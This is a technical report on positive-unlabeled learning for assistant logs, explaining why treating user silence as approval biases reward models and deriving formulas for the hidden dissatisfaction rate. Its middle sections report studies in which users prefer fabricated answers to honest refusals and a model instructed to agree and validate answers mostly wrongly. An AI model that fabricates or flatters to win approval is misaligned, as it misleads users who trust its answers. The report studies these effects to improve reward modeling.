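# Positive-unlabeled learning when user silence is treated as approval

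## Why a conversation without a complaint is not a satisfied one

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a classifier to tell two classes apart when some members of one class are labeled and everything else is unlabeled. The classifier never sees a confirmed member of the other class. Logs from deployed AI assistants often have this form. Suppose an operator has 10,000 conversations, and in 300 of them the user complained, for instance by writing that the answer was wrong or by pressing a thumbs-down button. The other 9,700 contain no complaint and no praise, so the operator can't be certain that any of those users were satisfied.

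An operator needs both successes and failures to train a reward model, so it may want to count the 9,700 as successes anyway. A reward model scores how good a response is, given the conversation that led up to it. The operator then trains the assistant to produce responses with higher scores. If the training labels mark as good a kind of response that in fact annoyed people, the score for that kind of response rises and the assistant produces more of it.

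Published methods have come close to coding silence as approval. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a language model judges whether each user message in past conversations is positive or negative feedback. Its prompt lists "good," "yes," and moving on to the next stage as typical positive feedback. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) trained a scoring function on several such signals. Under one of its labeling rules, a chatbot's turn counted as good whenever the next human message had at least five words and a positive or neutral tone. The turn would have counted as good even if the user was patiently asking the same question again. The paper calls these signals coarse proxies, and its purpose was to study what happens when one optimizes them.

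### Two explanations of a silence

A user who doesn't complain may be satisfied and see no reason to say so, or may be dissatisfied and keep quiet. Both happen, and there is some evidence on each.

The best evidence for reading silence as satisfaction comes from a study of Amazon's Alexa, *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (Park, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers had Alexa ask some users whether it had answered their question, and gave 7,447 of these exchanges to trained annotators. In about 35%, the user answered neither yes nor no. The largest group of these users said nothing, and most of their silences followed a satisfying experience. But Alexa could not ask users who interrupted to end the exchange, which Park and colleagues describe as strongly correlated with dissatisfaction. The study's silences therefore came only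 from users who had not interrupted and had just been given a chance to complain.

*When chatbots fail* (Zhang, Liang and Wu, 2024) describes four ways users cope after a chatbot has let them down, including acceptance and withdrawal. A user who accepts a poor answer or closes the window may leave nothing in the log that anyone would code as a complaint.

A more direct test needs the user's own verdict on each response, which logs almost never contain. *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (2023) collected such verdicts by asking people to go back through their recent ChatGPT conversations and mark the responses that had dissatisfied them. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) took the English part of that dataset, 824 user messages from 107 conversations, and tested whether a model could pick out the messages that came right after a dissatisfying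 response. About 17.8% of the messages did, including one that just said "SHORTER", from a user who had asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop. The best detectors scored about 33% on the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that did follow a dissatisfying response, averaged over looser and stricter thresholds. Random guessing scores 17.8%.

So users' next messages contain some signs of dissatisfaction, but these detectors missed much of it. The dataset is small, and the 17.8% figure can't be generalized to ordinary traffic because participants submitted only conversations in which something had displeased them.

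Feedback buttons record even less dissatisfaction than text does. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of some 36,000 turns, in about 2% of conversations. Automated tone analysis classed about 7% of turns as negative. An operator who counted only thumbs-down presses would have treated nearly all of those negative turns as silence.

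### From 300 complaints to a number of dissatisfied users

A little notation makes it possible to say exactly what the operator does not know.

| Symbol | Meaning | Name in the PU literature |
|---|---|---|
| x | what the log records about a conversation, such as its text, length and topic | attributes or features |
| D | 1 if the response left the user dissatisfied, whether or not the user said so; otherwise 0 | class (y) |
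| C | 1 if the log contains a complaint, under a stated rule for what counts as one; 0 for silence | label indicator (s) |
| α | dissatisfaction rate: the share of all conversations that left the user dissatisfied | class prior |
| c | label frequency: the share of dissatisfied users who complain | label frequency |
| e(x) | complaint propensity: the chance that a dissatisfied user complains in a conversation with features x | propensity score |

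In symbols, α = Pr(D = 1), c = Pr(C = 1 | D = 1) and e(x) = Pr(C = 1 | D = 1, x). The operator sees x and C for every conversation but never D.

PU learning assumes that only members of the labeled class ever receive a label. For the log, this means that a satisfied user never complains. Elkan and Noto (2008) state this assumption as an equation in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. In this report's notation, it is Pr(C = 1 | D = 0, x) = 0. Whether the assumption holds depends on the rule for coding complaints. It would fail, for example, if the rule counted every message containing the word "no" as a complaint.

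Given the premise, the relation between c and α takes three lines:

c = Pr(C = 1 | D = 1)

 = Pr(C = 1 and D = 1) / Pr(D = 1)

 = Pr(C = 1) / α

The second line is the definition of conditional probability. The third uses the premise: if every complaint comes from a dissatisfied user, then the conversations with both a complaint and a dissatisfied user are simply the conversations with a complaint. Rearranging gives

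α = Pr(C = 1) / c.

The operator can find Pr(C = 1) by counting, which gives 300 out of 10,000, or 0.03. The derivation doesn't require all dissatisfied users to be equally likely to complain, because c is the average of e(x) over the dissatisfied conversations, and e(x) may vary widely among them.

The same reasoning gives the share of silent users who are dissatisfied. A fraction 1 − c of the dissatisfied say nothing, so

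Pr(D = 1 | C = 0) = (1 − c) α / (1 − Pr(C = 1)).

Here is what the running example looks like for three values of c.

| Share of dissatisfied users who complain (c) | Dissatisfied users in total | Dissatisfied users among the silent | Share of the 9,700 silences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 700 | 7.2% |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 27.8% |

Every row has the same 300 complaints and 9,700 silences, so which row is true can't be determined from the number of complaints. An operator could report that 97%, 90% or 70% of users were satisfied, and the counts would fit each claim. They would fit any value of c down to 0.03, at which point all 10,000 users were dissatisfied and only 3% of them complained.

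Coding silence as approval amounts to choosing the top row. People can easily make this choice without noticing, because filling in the missing labels with "satisfied" and running a standard training program assumes c = 1 without anyone having to write it. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020), the standard survey of the field, lists the assumption that all unlabeled examples belong to the unlabeled class as the simplest and most naive one. It adds that this assumption obviously does not hold, but that practitioners often use it anyway because it lets them apply ordinary supervised methods.

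At c = 0.3, 700 of the 1,000 dissatisfied conversations go into training marked as satisfied, so the labels are wrong for most of the cases that the operator most wants to find. These errors make up only 7.2% of the "satisfied" labels, which makes them easy to mistake for tolerable noise. A larger log does not help. With 100,000 conversations and 3,000 complaints, 70% of the dissatisfied conversations would still be marked as satisfied, and there would still be no errors in the other direction.

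The identity also requires the complaints and the silences to come from the same log. If an operator instead gathers complaints from a support inbox and adds a random sample of conversations, the share of complaints in the combined data depends on how many the operator gathered, and dividing it by c gives a meaningless number. PU researchers call this the case-control scenario, and they call an ordinary log the single-training-set scenario. Elkan and Noto stress the difference because no one can work out α from case-control data, even if every dissatisfied user is equally likely to complain. Bekker and Davis give separate conversion formulas for the two scenarios and advise checking which one a piece of software assumes.

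### What "positive" means, and where the method comes from

The term PU learning dates from the early 2000s and arose from problems unrelated to chatbots. Medical records, a standard case, list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but seldom the diseases a patient does not have. Bekker and Davis point out that a record without a diabetes diagnosis may belong to a healthy person or to a diabetic who never went to a doctor. In advertising, a click shows interest, but an ad that a user did not click may have been dull or may have gone unnoticed. Recommender systems have the same problem with purchases. *Turning Noise into Value* (2025) describes the items a user never interacted with as a mixture of those the user dislikes and those the user has not yet discovered.

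Elkan and Noto were able to count the positives hidden in their unlabeled data. They wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialized database on signaling across cell membranes. Their labeled examples were 2,453 records from that database, and their unlabeled examples were 4,906 records drawn at random from a general one. In earlier work they had checked the unlabeled records by hand and found that 348 of them, about 7%, belonged in the specialized database. Treating all the unlabeled records as negatives would have trained the classifier to reject the proteins it was meant to find.

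In all of these cases, "positive" is the name of the class that sometimes gets a label. It doesn't mean "good", just as a positive diagnosis isn't good news for the patient. In a log of complaints, the labeled class is the dissatisfied one, so in PU terms the "positive" conversations are the ones that went wrong. A user who complained corresponds to the diagnosed patient, and a user who was dissatisfied but kept quiet corresponds to the undiagnosed diabetic. Park and colleagues set up their Alexa model this way. It predicts the probability that the user is dissatisfied, because finding defective experiences mattered more to them than confirming good ones.

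The roles switch back if the operator's signal is a sign of approval, such as a like or a user copying an answer to use elsewhere. Satisfied users are then the labeled class, and the unlabeled conversations mix dissatisfied users with satisfied ones who gave no signal. Recommender systems usually work this way, so code written for them uses "positive" to mean "liked". Feeding complaints into that code without switching the classes would train a model to recommend what people complain about.

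### A satisfied user may have a wrong answer

Even if PU learning identified every dissatisfied user who didn't complain, it would not show whether the responses were good, because D records only whether the user was satisfied. A user who receives a false answer, believes it and leaves content has D = 0, so the conversation counts as satisfied by definition.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 participants a series of 18 exchanges that included correct answers, fabricated answers and, for most participants, refusals to answer. Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers, but they preferred the fabrications to the refusals, even though they rated the fabrications as less accurate than the correct answers. So when a system doesn't know the answer, an honest refusal is more likely to displease users than a fabrication.

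Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found that people can be more satisfied with a less reliable assistant. They gave one language model four sets of instructions and ran a truthfulness test in which a simulated user kept pushing back. The model answered 81.9% of questions correctly when told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree and validate. In two studies with about 200 people each, participants found the accurate version less satisfying than any of the others. These participants were discussing policy questions or getting feedback on emails, so they were not rating the wrong answers from the truthfulness test. The quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably between versions, and the studies do not show that the less accurate versions left participants worse off.

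Users are usually dissatisfied for reasons other than inaccuracy. In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, responses that missed what the user wanted made up 32% of the reported problems, lack of depth or originality 21%, format and tone 20%, and inaccurate information 16%. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of user experience in longer conversations, factual errors account for only 6.8% of instances, far fewer than excessive length or misread intentions. Users can report only the errors they notice, so such reports probably understate how often answers are wrong.

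Dissatisfaction is still a useful guide to quality. See and Manning (2021) found that the dissatisfaction a chatbot's users expressed correlated with its errors, and that a model trained to predict dissatisfaction could pick out better responses from a set of candidates. But the correlation is loose. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. If the operator in the running example learned D for all 10,000 conversations, they could identify all 700 or 2,700 silent dissatisfied users, but they would still need somebody to check the answers to find the satisfied users who got wrong ones.

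## Sorting a log into complaints, praise and silence

Logs contain button presses, messages and timestamps, but complaints aren't marked. The operator has to write a rule that labels every conversation C = 1 or C = 0. The choice of rule affects how many complaints are counted (300 in the running example) and how many of them come from people who were dissatisfied.

### What could count as a complaint

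A thumbs-down is the clearest sign of dissatisfaction, but few users press the button. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found 65 dislikes in a sample of 40,000 sessions for *UXBench*, a benchmark built from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant. They point out that pressing the button does almost nothing to help users with their task. To find other signs, they studied the turns around explicit dislikes, wrote rules to detect similar behavior elsewhere, and had a language model check the matches.

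| Signal | What the rule looks for | Count in 40,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | a new message whose wording is very close to the previous request | 10,337 |
| Rephrase | the same request in somewhat different words | 4,773 |
| Skim | a new message that comes too soon for the user to have read the response | 756 |
| Complain | fixed patterns of dissatisfied wording | 199 |
| Dismiss | fixed patterns of dissatisfied wording | 187 |
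| Dislike | a press of the dislike button | 65 |

Verbal complaints are usually easy to recognize. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which sorted people's messages to ChatGPT into types, gives "thats still wrong" as an example. Corrections are nearly as clear when they refer to an earlier request, as in "I asked for Python, not C++." They are less clear when the user adds a new requirement, because the user may have read a good answer and then realized they want something else.

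Repeating and rephrasing are far more common and harder to interpret. A user who asks the same question twice has often received a bad answer the first time, but may also want a second version of a poem. Word overlap can mislead, since a user who asks "What is the capital of France?" and then "What is the capital of Spain?" may be working through a list. A rule that searches for "thanks" would code some repeated requests as praise. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) tests a learning assistant on simulated users, and one of their scripted behaviors is a "polite complaint," in which the user says thanks and then asks for the same thing again in other words.

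The skim rule applies when the user writes again within 30 seconds and the delay in seconds is less than 0.15 times the length of the response. If length is measured in characters, as it is in the benchmark's other statistics, the second condition makes no difference for responses longer than 200 characters. The benchmark's responses average about 750 to 840 characters, so for a typical response the rule depends only on the 30-second threshold, and some users who write again that quickly will have found what they needed in the first line.

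Users who drop the topic or leave may have finished, or they may have given up. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, messages of frustration were among the strongest negative predictors of continued engagement, but short thank-you messages often came at the end of a successful exchange. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of what stops people from giving chatbots useful feedback, found that users alternated between very short inputs and abandoning the conversation. Some departures are therefore failures, but every conversation ends, so a rule that counted leaving as a complaint would need other evidence in the log to tell bad endings from good ones.

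### The label frequency depends on the rule

The label frequency c has no value until the operator has decided what complaining is. The counts from *UXBench* show how far it can move. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the 40,000 sessions left the user dissatisfied, and that no session contained more than one of the six signals. (If signals overlap, the lower rows of the table are too high.)

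| What the operator counts as a complaint | Complaints | Pr(C = 1) | c, if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes only | 65 | 0.16% | 0.3% |
| Dislikes, verbal complaints and dismissals | 451 | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| All six signals | 16,317 | 40.8% | 82% |

An operator who takes a value of c from another study therefore has to use that study's coding rule as well. If the study had found that 10% of dissatisfied users complain, dividing the first row's 0.16% by 0.1 would give a dissatisfaction rate of 1.6%. Dividing the last row's 40.8% by 0.1 would give 408%, which is impossible.

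The last row also assumes that everyone who repeated, rephrased or skimmed was dissatisfied, which is doubtful. Broad rules catch more dissatisfied users, but also more satisfied ones. A good reason to code cautiously is that PU learning copes much better with missed complaints than with false ones. A missed complaint only lowers c, which the methods already allow to be below 1, while a false complaint violates the premise that satisfied users never complain. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) similarly told the language model that annotated its coding-agent logs that it was "better to miss than to mislabel," and required every label to cite specific words from the user's message. But cautious coding leaves only 65 dislikes, which is very few to train a classifier on.

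The rule also has to specify which response a complaint refers to. Nam and colleagues, studying Google developers, treated each message as a judgment of the response just before it. This is reasonable for "that's wrong," but if a developer discovers on the tenth turn that the code from the third turn was broken, this rule assigns the complaint to the ninth. The error doesn't affect an estimate of α for whole conversations, because the conversation contains a complaint either way, but it matters if the operator later trains a model to score individual responses.

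### Messages with no verdict

Most follow-up messages contain neither a complaint nor praise. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. It classed about 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The Qwen Team got similar proportions from 535,737 annotated rounds of work with coding agents. Excluding the rounds in which users first described the task, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

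*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* coded some of these messages as approval because its prompt counted moving on as positive feedback. This was sensible in that study, which used a game where people described abstract shapes and a model tried to select the right ones. The game continued until the selection was exactly right or the players ran out of turns, so someone who moved on to the next shape had probably seen that the last choice was correct. Over six rounds of play and retraining, the share of successful games rose from 31% to 82%.

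The researchers also had people judge whether the player was satisfied with each turn. More than 90% of the turns that the model classified as positive were positive or neutral in these judgments. This is a forgiving test of the coding rule, because neutral turns count as correct. Players could also easily see mistakes in this game and had a reason to object to them. Users of an ordinary assistant can leave whenever they like, and often can't tell whether an answer is right. An operator who codes their moving on as approval has to assume that nearly all dissatisfied users object first, meaning that c is close to 1.

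Peng and colleagues rejected that assumption. They instructed the annotating model not to infer satisfaction from a user continuing the topic, and they discarded most of the neutral messages. They then trained a reward model on the remaining labeled examples, about 186,000 in total. Discarding silence avoids guessing what it means, but the reward model then learns only from users who expressed a verdict, so the quality of its scores depends on how closely those users resemble everyone else. The remaining labels also can't show how common dissatisfaction is. In the sample of 10,000, 17 of every 18 verdicts were negative, but this doesn't mean that 94% of the responses failed.

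Peng and colleagues did not discard every neutral message. They recoded a neutral message as positive when it was close in meaning to a clearly positive message within two turns of it, which added about 12,310 examples. They checked 20 cases by hand, and 90% supported the idea. Their prompt also let the annotating model label unclear cases by the quality of the response. It could mark a case as positive if the response was good and negative if it was poor. These labels record the model's rating of the response, since the user had expressed no opinion.

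An older approach was to train a classifier to fill in the missing ratings. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) did this in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, using a method they called Juicer. They took a dataset in which crowdworkers had rated every chatbot reply, kept a random 20% of the ratings, and trained a classifier to predict whether each of the other replies was good or bad. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on good replies and on bad ones, was about 95% with the user's next message as input and about 75% without it. A chatbot retrained using the predicted labels and automatically corrected replies gave good replies 41.9% of the time, up from 33.2%.

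The 95% depended on how the researchers who built the dataset had collected it. Crowdworkers who disliked a reply had to explain in their next message what was wrong with it, so the classifier's input included explanations that ordinary users often don't write. On 923 replies from a real deployment of the chatbot BlenderBot 3, its balanced accuracy was about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier had not been trained on data from that deployment, which probably accounts for part of the drop. Shi and colleagues explicitly assume that a bad reply always draws a written explanation. An operator who has only complaints faces a further obstacle, because Juicer learned from ratings of both good and bad replies, and a log of complaints contains no confirmed good ones.

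The Qwen Team left neutral rounds out of the part of training that raises or lowers the probability of a response according to the user's verdict, but still trained the model to reproduce them as ordinary text. This is a mild form of approval, because training on a response makes similar responses more likely even if it quietly disappointed the user. The team believes that users typically go straight to the next requirement when the assistant has performed correctly, which would make many neutral rounds successes. Its annotations give limited support for this, because only 18.7% of the neutral labels were high-confidence, compared with 81.8% of the negative ones.

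A coding scheme can also include a label for messages that don't show whether the user was satisfied. When Nam and colleagues labeled a sample of developers' messages by hand, they marked such messages "Cannot Judge", along with any that still had no clear label after about three minutes. Typical cases were an unrelated question or an error message pasted without comment. *Learning through Discernment* automates a similar step by asking a language model two questions. The first is whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and the prompt rules out silence, sarcasm, moving on without a word and thanking the assistant for its effort. The second asks for a score.

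This last treatment is the closest to PU learning, which keeps the silent conversations in the data and leaves D blank. PU learning needs them because they show what ordinary conversations look like, including those with unreported failures. Praise also gets C = 0, since it isn't a complaint. An operator could also treat praised responses as confirmed successes, but praise makes up only 1% to 3.5% of follow-up messages, and users who thank a chatbot may not be typical.

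### The last response in a conversation

Every method that relies on the user's next message to judge a response fails on the last response in a conversation, because no message follows it. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* leaves the model's final action in each game out of the training data for this reason. In the roughly 6,300 conversations that Nam and colleagues studied, these final responses made up about 17% of all responses and could not be coded. In about a third of the conversations, the user wrote only once, so there was nothing to code.

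If an operator drops these single-message conversations, α and c become the dissatisfaction rate and label frequency among people who wrote at least twice. The people who left after one answer may have been more or less satisfied than them. Keeping the conversations and giving them C = 0 is safer, and that value is accurate because the log shows no complaint.

Final responses may also include some of the worst ones. From a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues report that more than 83% of interactions ended immediately after a poor attempt by the assistant to recover. The complaint labels the response that provoked it, but the failed recovery gets no label, even though the user gave up right after it.

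### False complaints and unfair ones

The formula for α assumes that satisfied users never complain, and work on signs of approval assumes that dissatisfied users never show approval. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), for example, assumes that a user copies a response if and only if they like it and act on that preference. Hong and colleagues note, however, that someone may share a response because they are pleased with it or because they want to complain about it.

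Many false complaints are pasted error messages. Nam and colleagues found that their tone analysis often classed these as negative, because compiler output is full of words like "failed." They used a language model to separate the developer's words from the computer's output, then analyzed only the developer's words. Under their hand-labeling protocol, a new error counts as a sign of dissatisfaction if the assistant's last suggestion directly caused it, while an error pasted without comment is normally labeled "Cannot Judge."

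Complaints can also be unfair. Peng and colleagues noticed that users often responded negatively when a model correctly refused a sensitive request. These users were dissatisfied (D = 1), so coding their messages as complaints is correct, and the premise behind the formula for α still holds. But the operator can't conclude from these complaints that the responses were bad, and a reward model trained on these labels would learn to give proper refusals lower scores.

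To prevent this, Peng and colleagues had a language model go through the negative examples and look for refusals of harmful requests. It found about 572 unjustified complaints, which they corrected. They then tested a reward model with 4 billion parameters on pairs of responses, counting how often it gave the better response the higher score:

| Training data | Sensitive request, where refusing is better | Normal request, where helping is better |
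|---|---|---|
| With the correction | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Without the correction, the reward model gave the wrong response the higher score for most of the sensitive requests. The 572 examples were only about 0.3% of the training data, but they all biased the model in the same way on the same kind of response. The same number of errors spread across all topics would probably have had little effect.

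But the correction also made the reward model much more likely to favor an unhelpful response to a normal request, as the right-hand column shows. It is uncertain how much of the change in the left-hand column comes from the 572 examples. When Peng and colleagues kept the correction but left out the step that recoded neutral messages as positive, accuracy on sensitive requests fell to 68.3%, although that step has nothing to do with refusals. Accuracy on these requests seems to shift easily when the training data changes.

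The Qwen Team handled unfair complaints by recording whether the user's reaction in each round was negative and, separately, whether it was fair. If the assistant followed its instructions correctly and the user still rejected the result, the annotation is "negative" in one field and "unreasonable" in the other. With separate fields for PU learning, the operator can estimate α from all the complaints and still prevent the unfair ones from lowering the score of a good response.

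### What false complaints do to the dissatisfaction rate

Let f be the share of satisfied users whose conversations the rule wrongly codes as complaints, so f = Pr(C = 1 | D = 0). The complaints in the log then come from both groups:

Pr(C = 1) = cα + f(1 − α).

Dividing by c, as the formula tells the operator to do, gives

Pr(C = 1) / c = α + f(1 − α) / c.

The estimated share of dissatisfied users is too high by f(1 − α) / c. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 users are dissatisfied (α = 0.1) and 30% of them complain (c = 0.3), which gives 300 genuine complaints. If the rule also catches 1% of the 9,000 satisfied users (f = 0.01), it adds 90 false ones. The operator divides 390 by 0.3 and gets 1,300 dissatisfied users, which is 30% too many. Each false complaint adds 1/c users to this count, so the same number of false complaints causes a larger error when fewer dissatisfied users complain. One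 false complaint adds about 3.3 users at c = 0.3 and 10 at c = 0.1.

The formula is easy to repair if the operator knows what share of the coded complaints is genuine. Call this share q, so q = Pr(D = 1 | C = 1). The conversations with both a complaint and a dissatisfied user now make up q × Pr(C = 1) of the log, and the same derivation as before gives

α = q × Pr(C = 1) / c.

With 300 coded complaints, c = 0.3 and q = 0.85, the estimate falls from 1,000 dissatisfied users to 850.

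Estimating q from the log alone requires another assumption. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) describes methods that estimate both the class prior and the share of wrong labels, but they rely on mutual irreducibility. For the operator's log, this means that the dissatisfied conversations can't be a blend of satisfied conversations and something else, or vice versa. This condition may well fail in practice, because some dissatisfied users may behave exactly like satisfied ones until they leave. Reading a sample of complaints is simpler and doesn't need the condition.

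### Auditing a sample by hand

The protocol that Nam and colleagues used is a good starting point. A reader judges whether the user was satisfied, without trying to decide whether the answer was correct. The reader looks at the user's message first and assigns a label if that is enough to decide. Otherwise, the reader adds the user's previous message, the response in between and the assistant's next response, which may contain a clue such as an apology. An apology is weaker evidence if the assistant apologizes whenever anyone objects.

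Two of the researchers independently labeled 50 messages from each category and then discussed their disagreements. Their initial agreement was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automated labels matched the final human labels in 75% of cases overall and 85% in the negative class.

An audit of 50 complaints gives only a rough value for q. If 85% of them turn out to be genuine, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 95%. In the example with 300 complaints and c = 0.3, this puts the number of dissatisfied users between 750 and 950. Reading 400 complaints would narrow the interval to about 3.5 percentage points either side, but the example has only 300, so the operator could read them all.

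The operator should also read some silent conversations. They will contain complaints that the rule missed, such as a polite request for the same thing again, and the operator can use these to improve the rule. But the operator can't learn this way how many silent users were dissatisfied, because many left no sign of it and satisfaction is hard to predict from the response itself. Hong and colleagues asked three people with customer-service experience whether particular responses would satisfy the user. Their answers matched the labels derived from users' feedback in 68%, 74% and 66% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

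A random sample can also miss errors that are rare overall but concentrated in certain kinds of response. Peng and colleagues checked 100 random examples from their finished dataset and saw little noise. Even if they hadn't corrected the 572 complaints about refusals, the sample would have contained 0.3 of them on average, so the check would most likely have found none. To catch such errors, an operator should sample separately from the kinds of response where unfair complaints are likely, starting with refusals.

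## Which dissatisfied users complain, and how to test an assumption about it

Once every conversation is coded as complaint or silence, an operator can train a classifier on the codes. What the classifier learns depends on which dissatisfied users complain. If the 300 complaints in the running example come from a random sample of the dissatisfied users, the classifier can learn what dissatisfaction looks like in general. But if most come from developers whose code broke, it will tend to overlook other dissatisfied users.

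Nobody can tell from the log which of these is true, so PU researchers make assumptions. The assumptions have different consequences for a naive model, which the operator trains by coding every silent conversation as satisfied.

### What a naive model learns

The naive model's training label is C. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its score for a conversation approaches Pr(C = 1 | x), the chance that a conversation with features x contains a complaint. This chance is the product of two others:

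Pr(C = 1 | x) = Pr(C = 1 and D = 1 | x)

 = Pr(C = 1 | D = 1, x) × Pr(D = 1 | x)

 = e(x) × Pr(D = 1 | x).

The first line again relies on the premise that satisfied users never complain.

A conversation can therefore get a low score either because few users in similar conversations were dissatisfied or because few of the dissatisfied users complained. Suppose that 2% of conversations about tax contain a complaint. Perhaps 4% of these users were dissatisfied and half of them complained, or perhaps 80% were dissatisfied and one in 40 of them complained. The naive model gives a score of 2% in both cases.

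### When every dissatisfied user is equally likely to complain

The simplest assumption is that e(x) has the same value, c, for every conversation. PU researchers call this selected completely at random (SCAR), a condition that Elkan and Noto formalized. The naive model then learns

Pr(C = 1 | x) = c × Pr(D = 1 | x).

The naive model's probabilities are the true ones multiplied by c. At c = 0.3, a conversation with a 90% chance of dissatisfaction scores 27%, and no conversation can score above 30%. An operator who flags everything above 50%, the usual default, would flag nothing. But multiplying every probability by the same number doesn't change their order, so the conversations with the highest scores are still the ones most likely to have left the user dissatisfied. If the operator only wants to review the 500 most likely cases, the naive model is good enough.

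An operator who knows c can also recover the probabilities by dividing every score by c. A similar formula gives the chance that a particular silent user was dissatisfied:

Pr(D = 1 | C = 0, x) = ((1 − c) / c) × Pr(C = 1 | x) / Pr(C = 0 | x).

This comes to about 86% for the conversation that scored 27%. It is slightly below 90% because the user's silence is weak evidence of satisfaction.

Under SCAR, the complaints are also a representative sample of all dissatisfied conversations. If a model flags 80% of the complaints held out of training, it should also flag about 80% of the conversations in which a dissatisfied user didn't complain.

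Bekker and Davis say SCAR is popular because it lets people use ordinary classifiers with small changes. They add that it is often reasonable when researchers collect the labeled examples separately, as in the case-control scenario. It is harder to defend for a log in which users decide whether to speak up, because it would mean that a user who found an answer a little too long is as likely to complain as one who lost an afternoon to a bad command. The assumption is still common, and *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes it as standard.

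#### Naive logistic regression

The result about ranking assumes the model is flexible enough to learn Pr(C = 1 | x) exactly. Logistic regression, a widely used classifier, usually isn't. It multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the sum t into a probability with the S-shaped curve σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), which rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose dissatisfaction follows a logistic model, so Pr(D = 1 | x) = σ(β · x), where β is the list of true coefficients. Under SCAR, the chance of a complaint is cσ(β · x). This curve levels off at c instead of 1, so no logistic curve fits it exactly. Fitting one anyway produces a flatter curve, with smaller coefficients.

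*Different strategies of fitting logistic regression for positive and unlabelled data*, by Teisseyre, Mielniczuk and Łazęcka, works out how much the coefficients shrink. For a fairly wide class of feature distributions, including the normal distribution, naive logistic regression multiplies every true coefficient by the same number η. If the features are normal with mean zero and the model has no intercept (a constant added to the sum), η is at most c, so at c = 0.3 a coefficient of 2 shrinks to 0.6 or less. The ranking does not change, because all the coefficients shrink in the same proportion.

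Most operators would include an intercept, which can absorb part of the effect. At any point, the slope of the naive log-odds equals the true slope times (1 − p) / (1 − cp), where p is the chance of dissatisfaction at that point. At c = 0.3, this factor is 0.93 for p = 0.1 and 0.14 for p = 0.9, so the slope flattens much more where dissatisfaction is likely.

The researchers checked this on nine benchmark datasets. They knew the true classes and hid labels at random, so SCAR held by construction. They measured ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The naive model's AUC was only 0.005 to 0.030 below that of a model trained on the true classes. Its probabilities were worse, and dividing them by c did not fully correct them because the model's probability curve had the wrong shape. A method that estimated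 c and the coefficients together gave more accurate probabilities on most of the datasets.

### When clearer cases draw more complaints

A weaker assumption is that users complain more often in conversations that are more clearly bad. He, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Instance-Dependent PU Learning by Bayesian Optimal Relabeling*, introduced a version of it known as the probabilistic-gap assumption. The gap is the chance that a conversation with features x left the user dissatisfied, minus the chance that it left them satisfied:

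Pr(D = 1 | x) − Pr(D = 0 | x).

The assumption is that e(x) rises with this gap. The gap equals 2p − 1, where p = Pr(D = 1 | x), so the assumption means that e(x) rises with p.

The naive model also ranks conversations correctly here. Its score is e(x) × p, and a conversation with a higher p also has a higher e(x), so the product is higher. But its scores are no longer off from the true probabilities by a constant factor. Suppose e(x) is half of p. A conversation with p = 0.8 then has a propensity of 0.4 and a score of 0.32, while one with p = 0.4 has a propensity of 0.2 and a score of 0.08. The first is twice as likely as the second to involve a dissatisfied user, but its score is four times as high, so dividing both scores by the same c can't recover the true probabilities.

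Researchers sometimes assume SCAR where this assumption would fit better. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) uses PU learning to find statements worth fact-checking. It notes that annotators tend to mark only the statements they consider very clearly worth checking, but then assumes that the combined marks of several annotators form a random sample. This would be true if the annotators had unrelated ideas of what is clear. If they mostly agree, combining their marks adds more clear cases but still leaves out the doubtful ones.

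The assumption is weak for complaints because "clear" refers to how predictable dissatisfaction is from the features, not how upset the user was. For example, 80% of users might find one kind of answer too long, but only 2% of them complain. Another kind might contain code that fails for 40% of users, a quarter of whom complain. The naive model would score the long answers at 1.6% and the code at 10%, although the long answers disappoint twice as many people. An operator who relies on the probabilistic gap has to believe that few kinds of answers cause minor annoyance to many users.

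### When the chance of a complaint depends on recorded features

In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, Bekker and Davis (2018) proposed a more general assumption, called selected at random (SAR). The propensity can vary in any way, as long as it depends only on recorded features. The name is misleading because the labeled examples may be a heavily biased sample, and Bekker and Davis say in their tutorial slides that "selected conditionally at random" would be better. SCAR and the probabilistic gap are both special cases of SAR.

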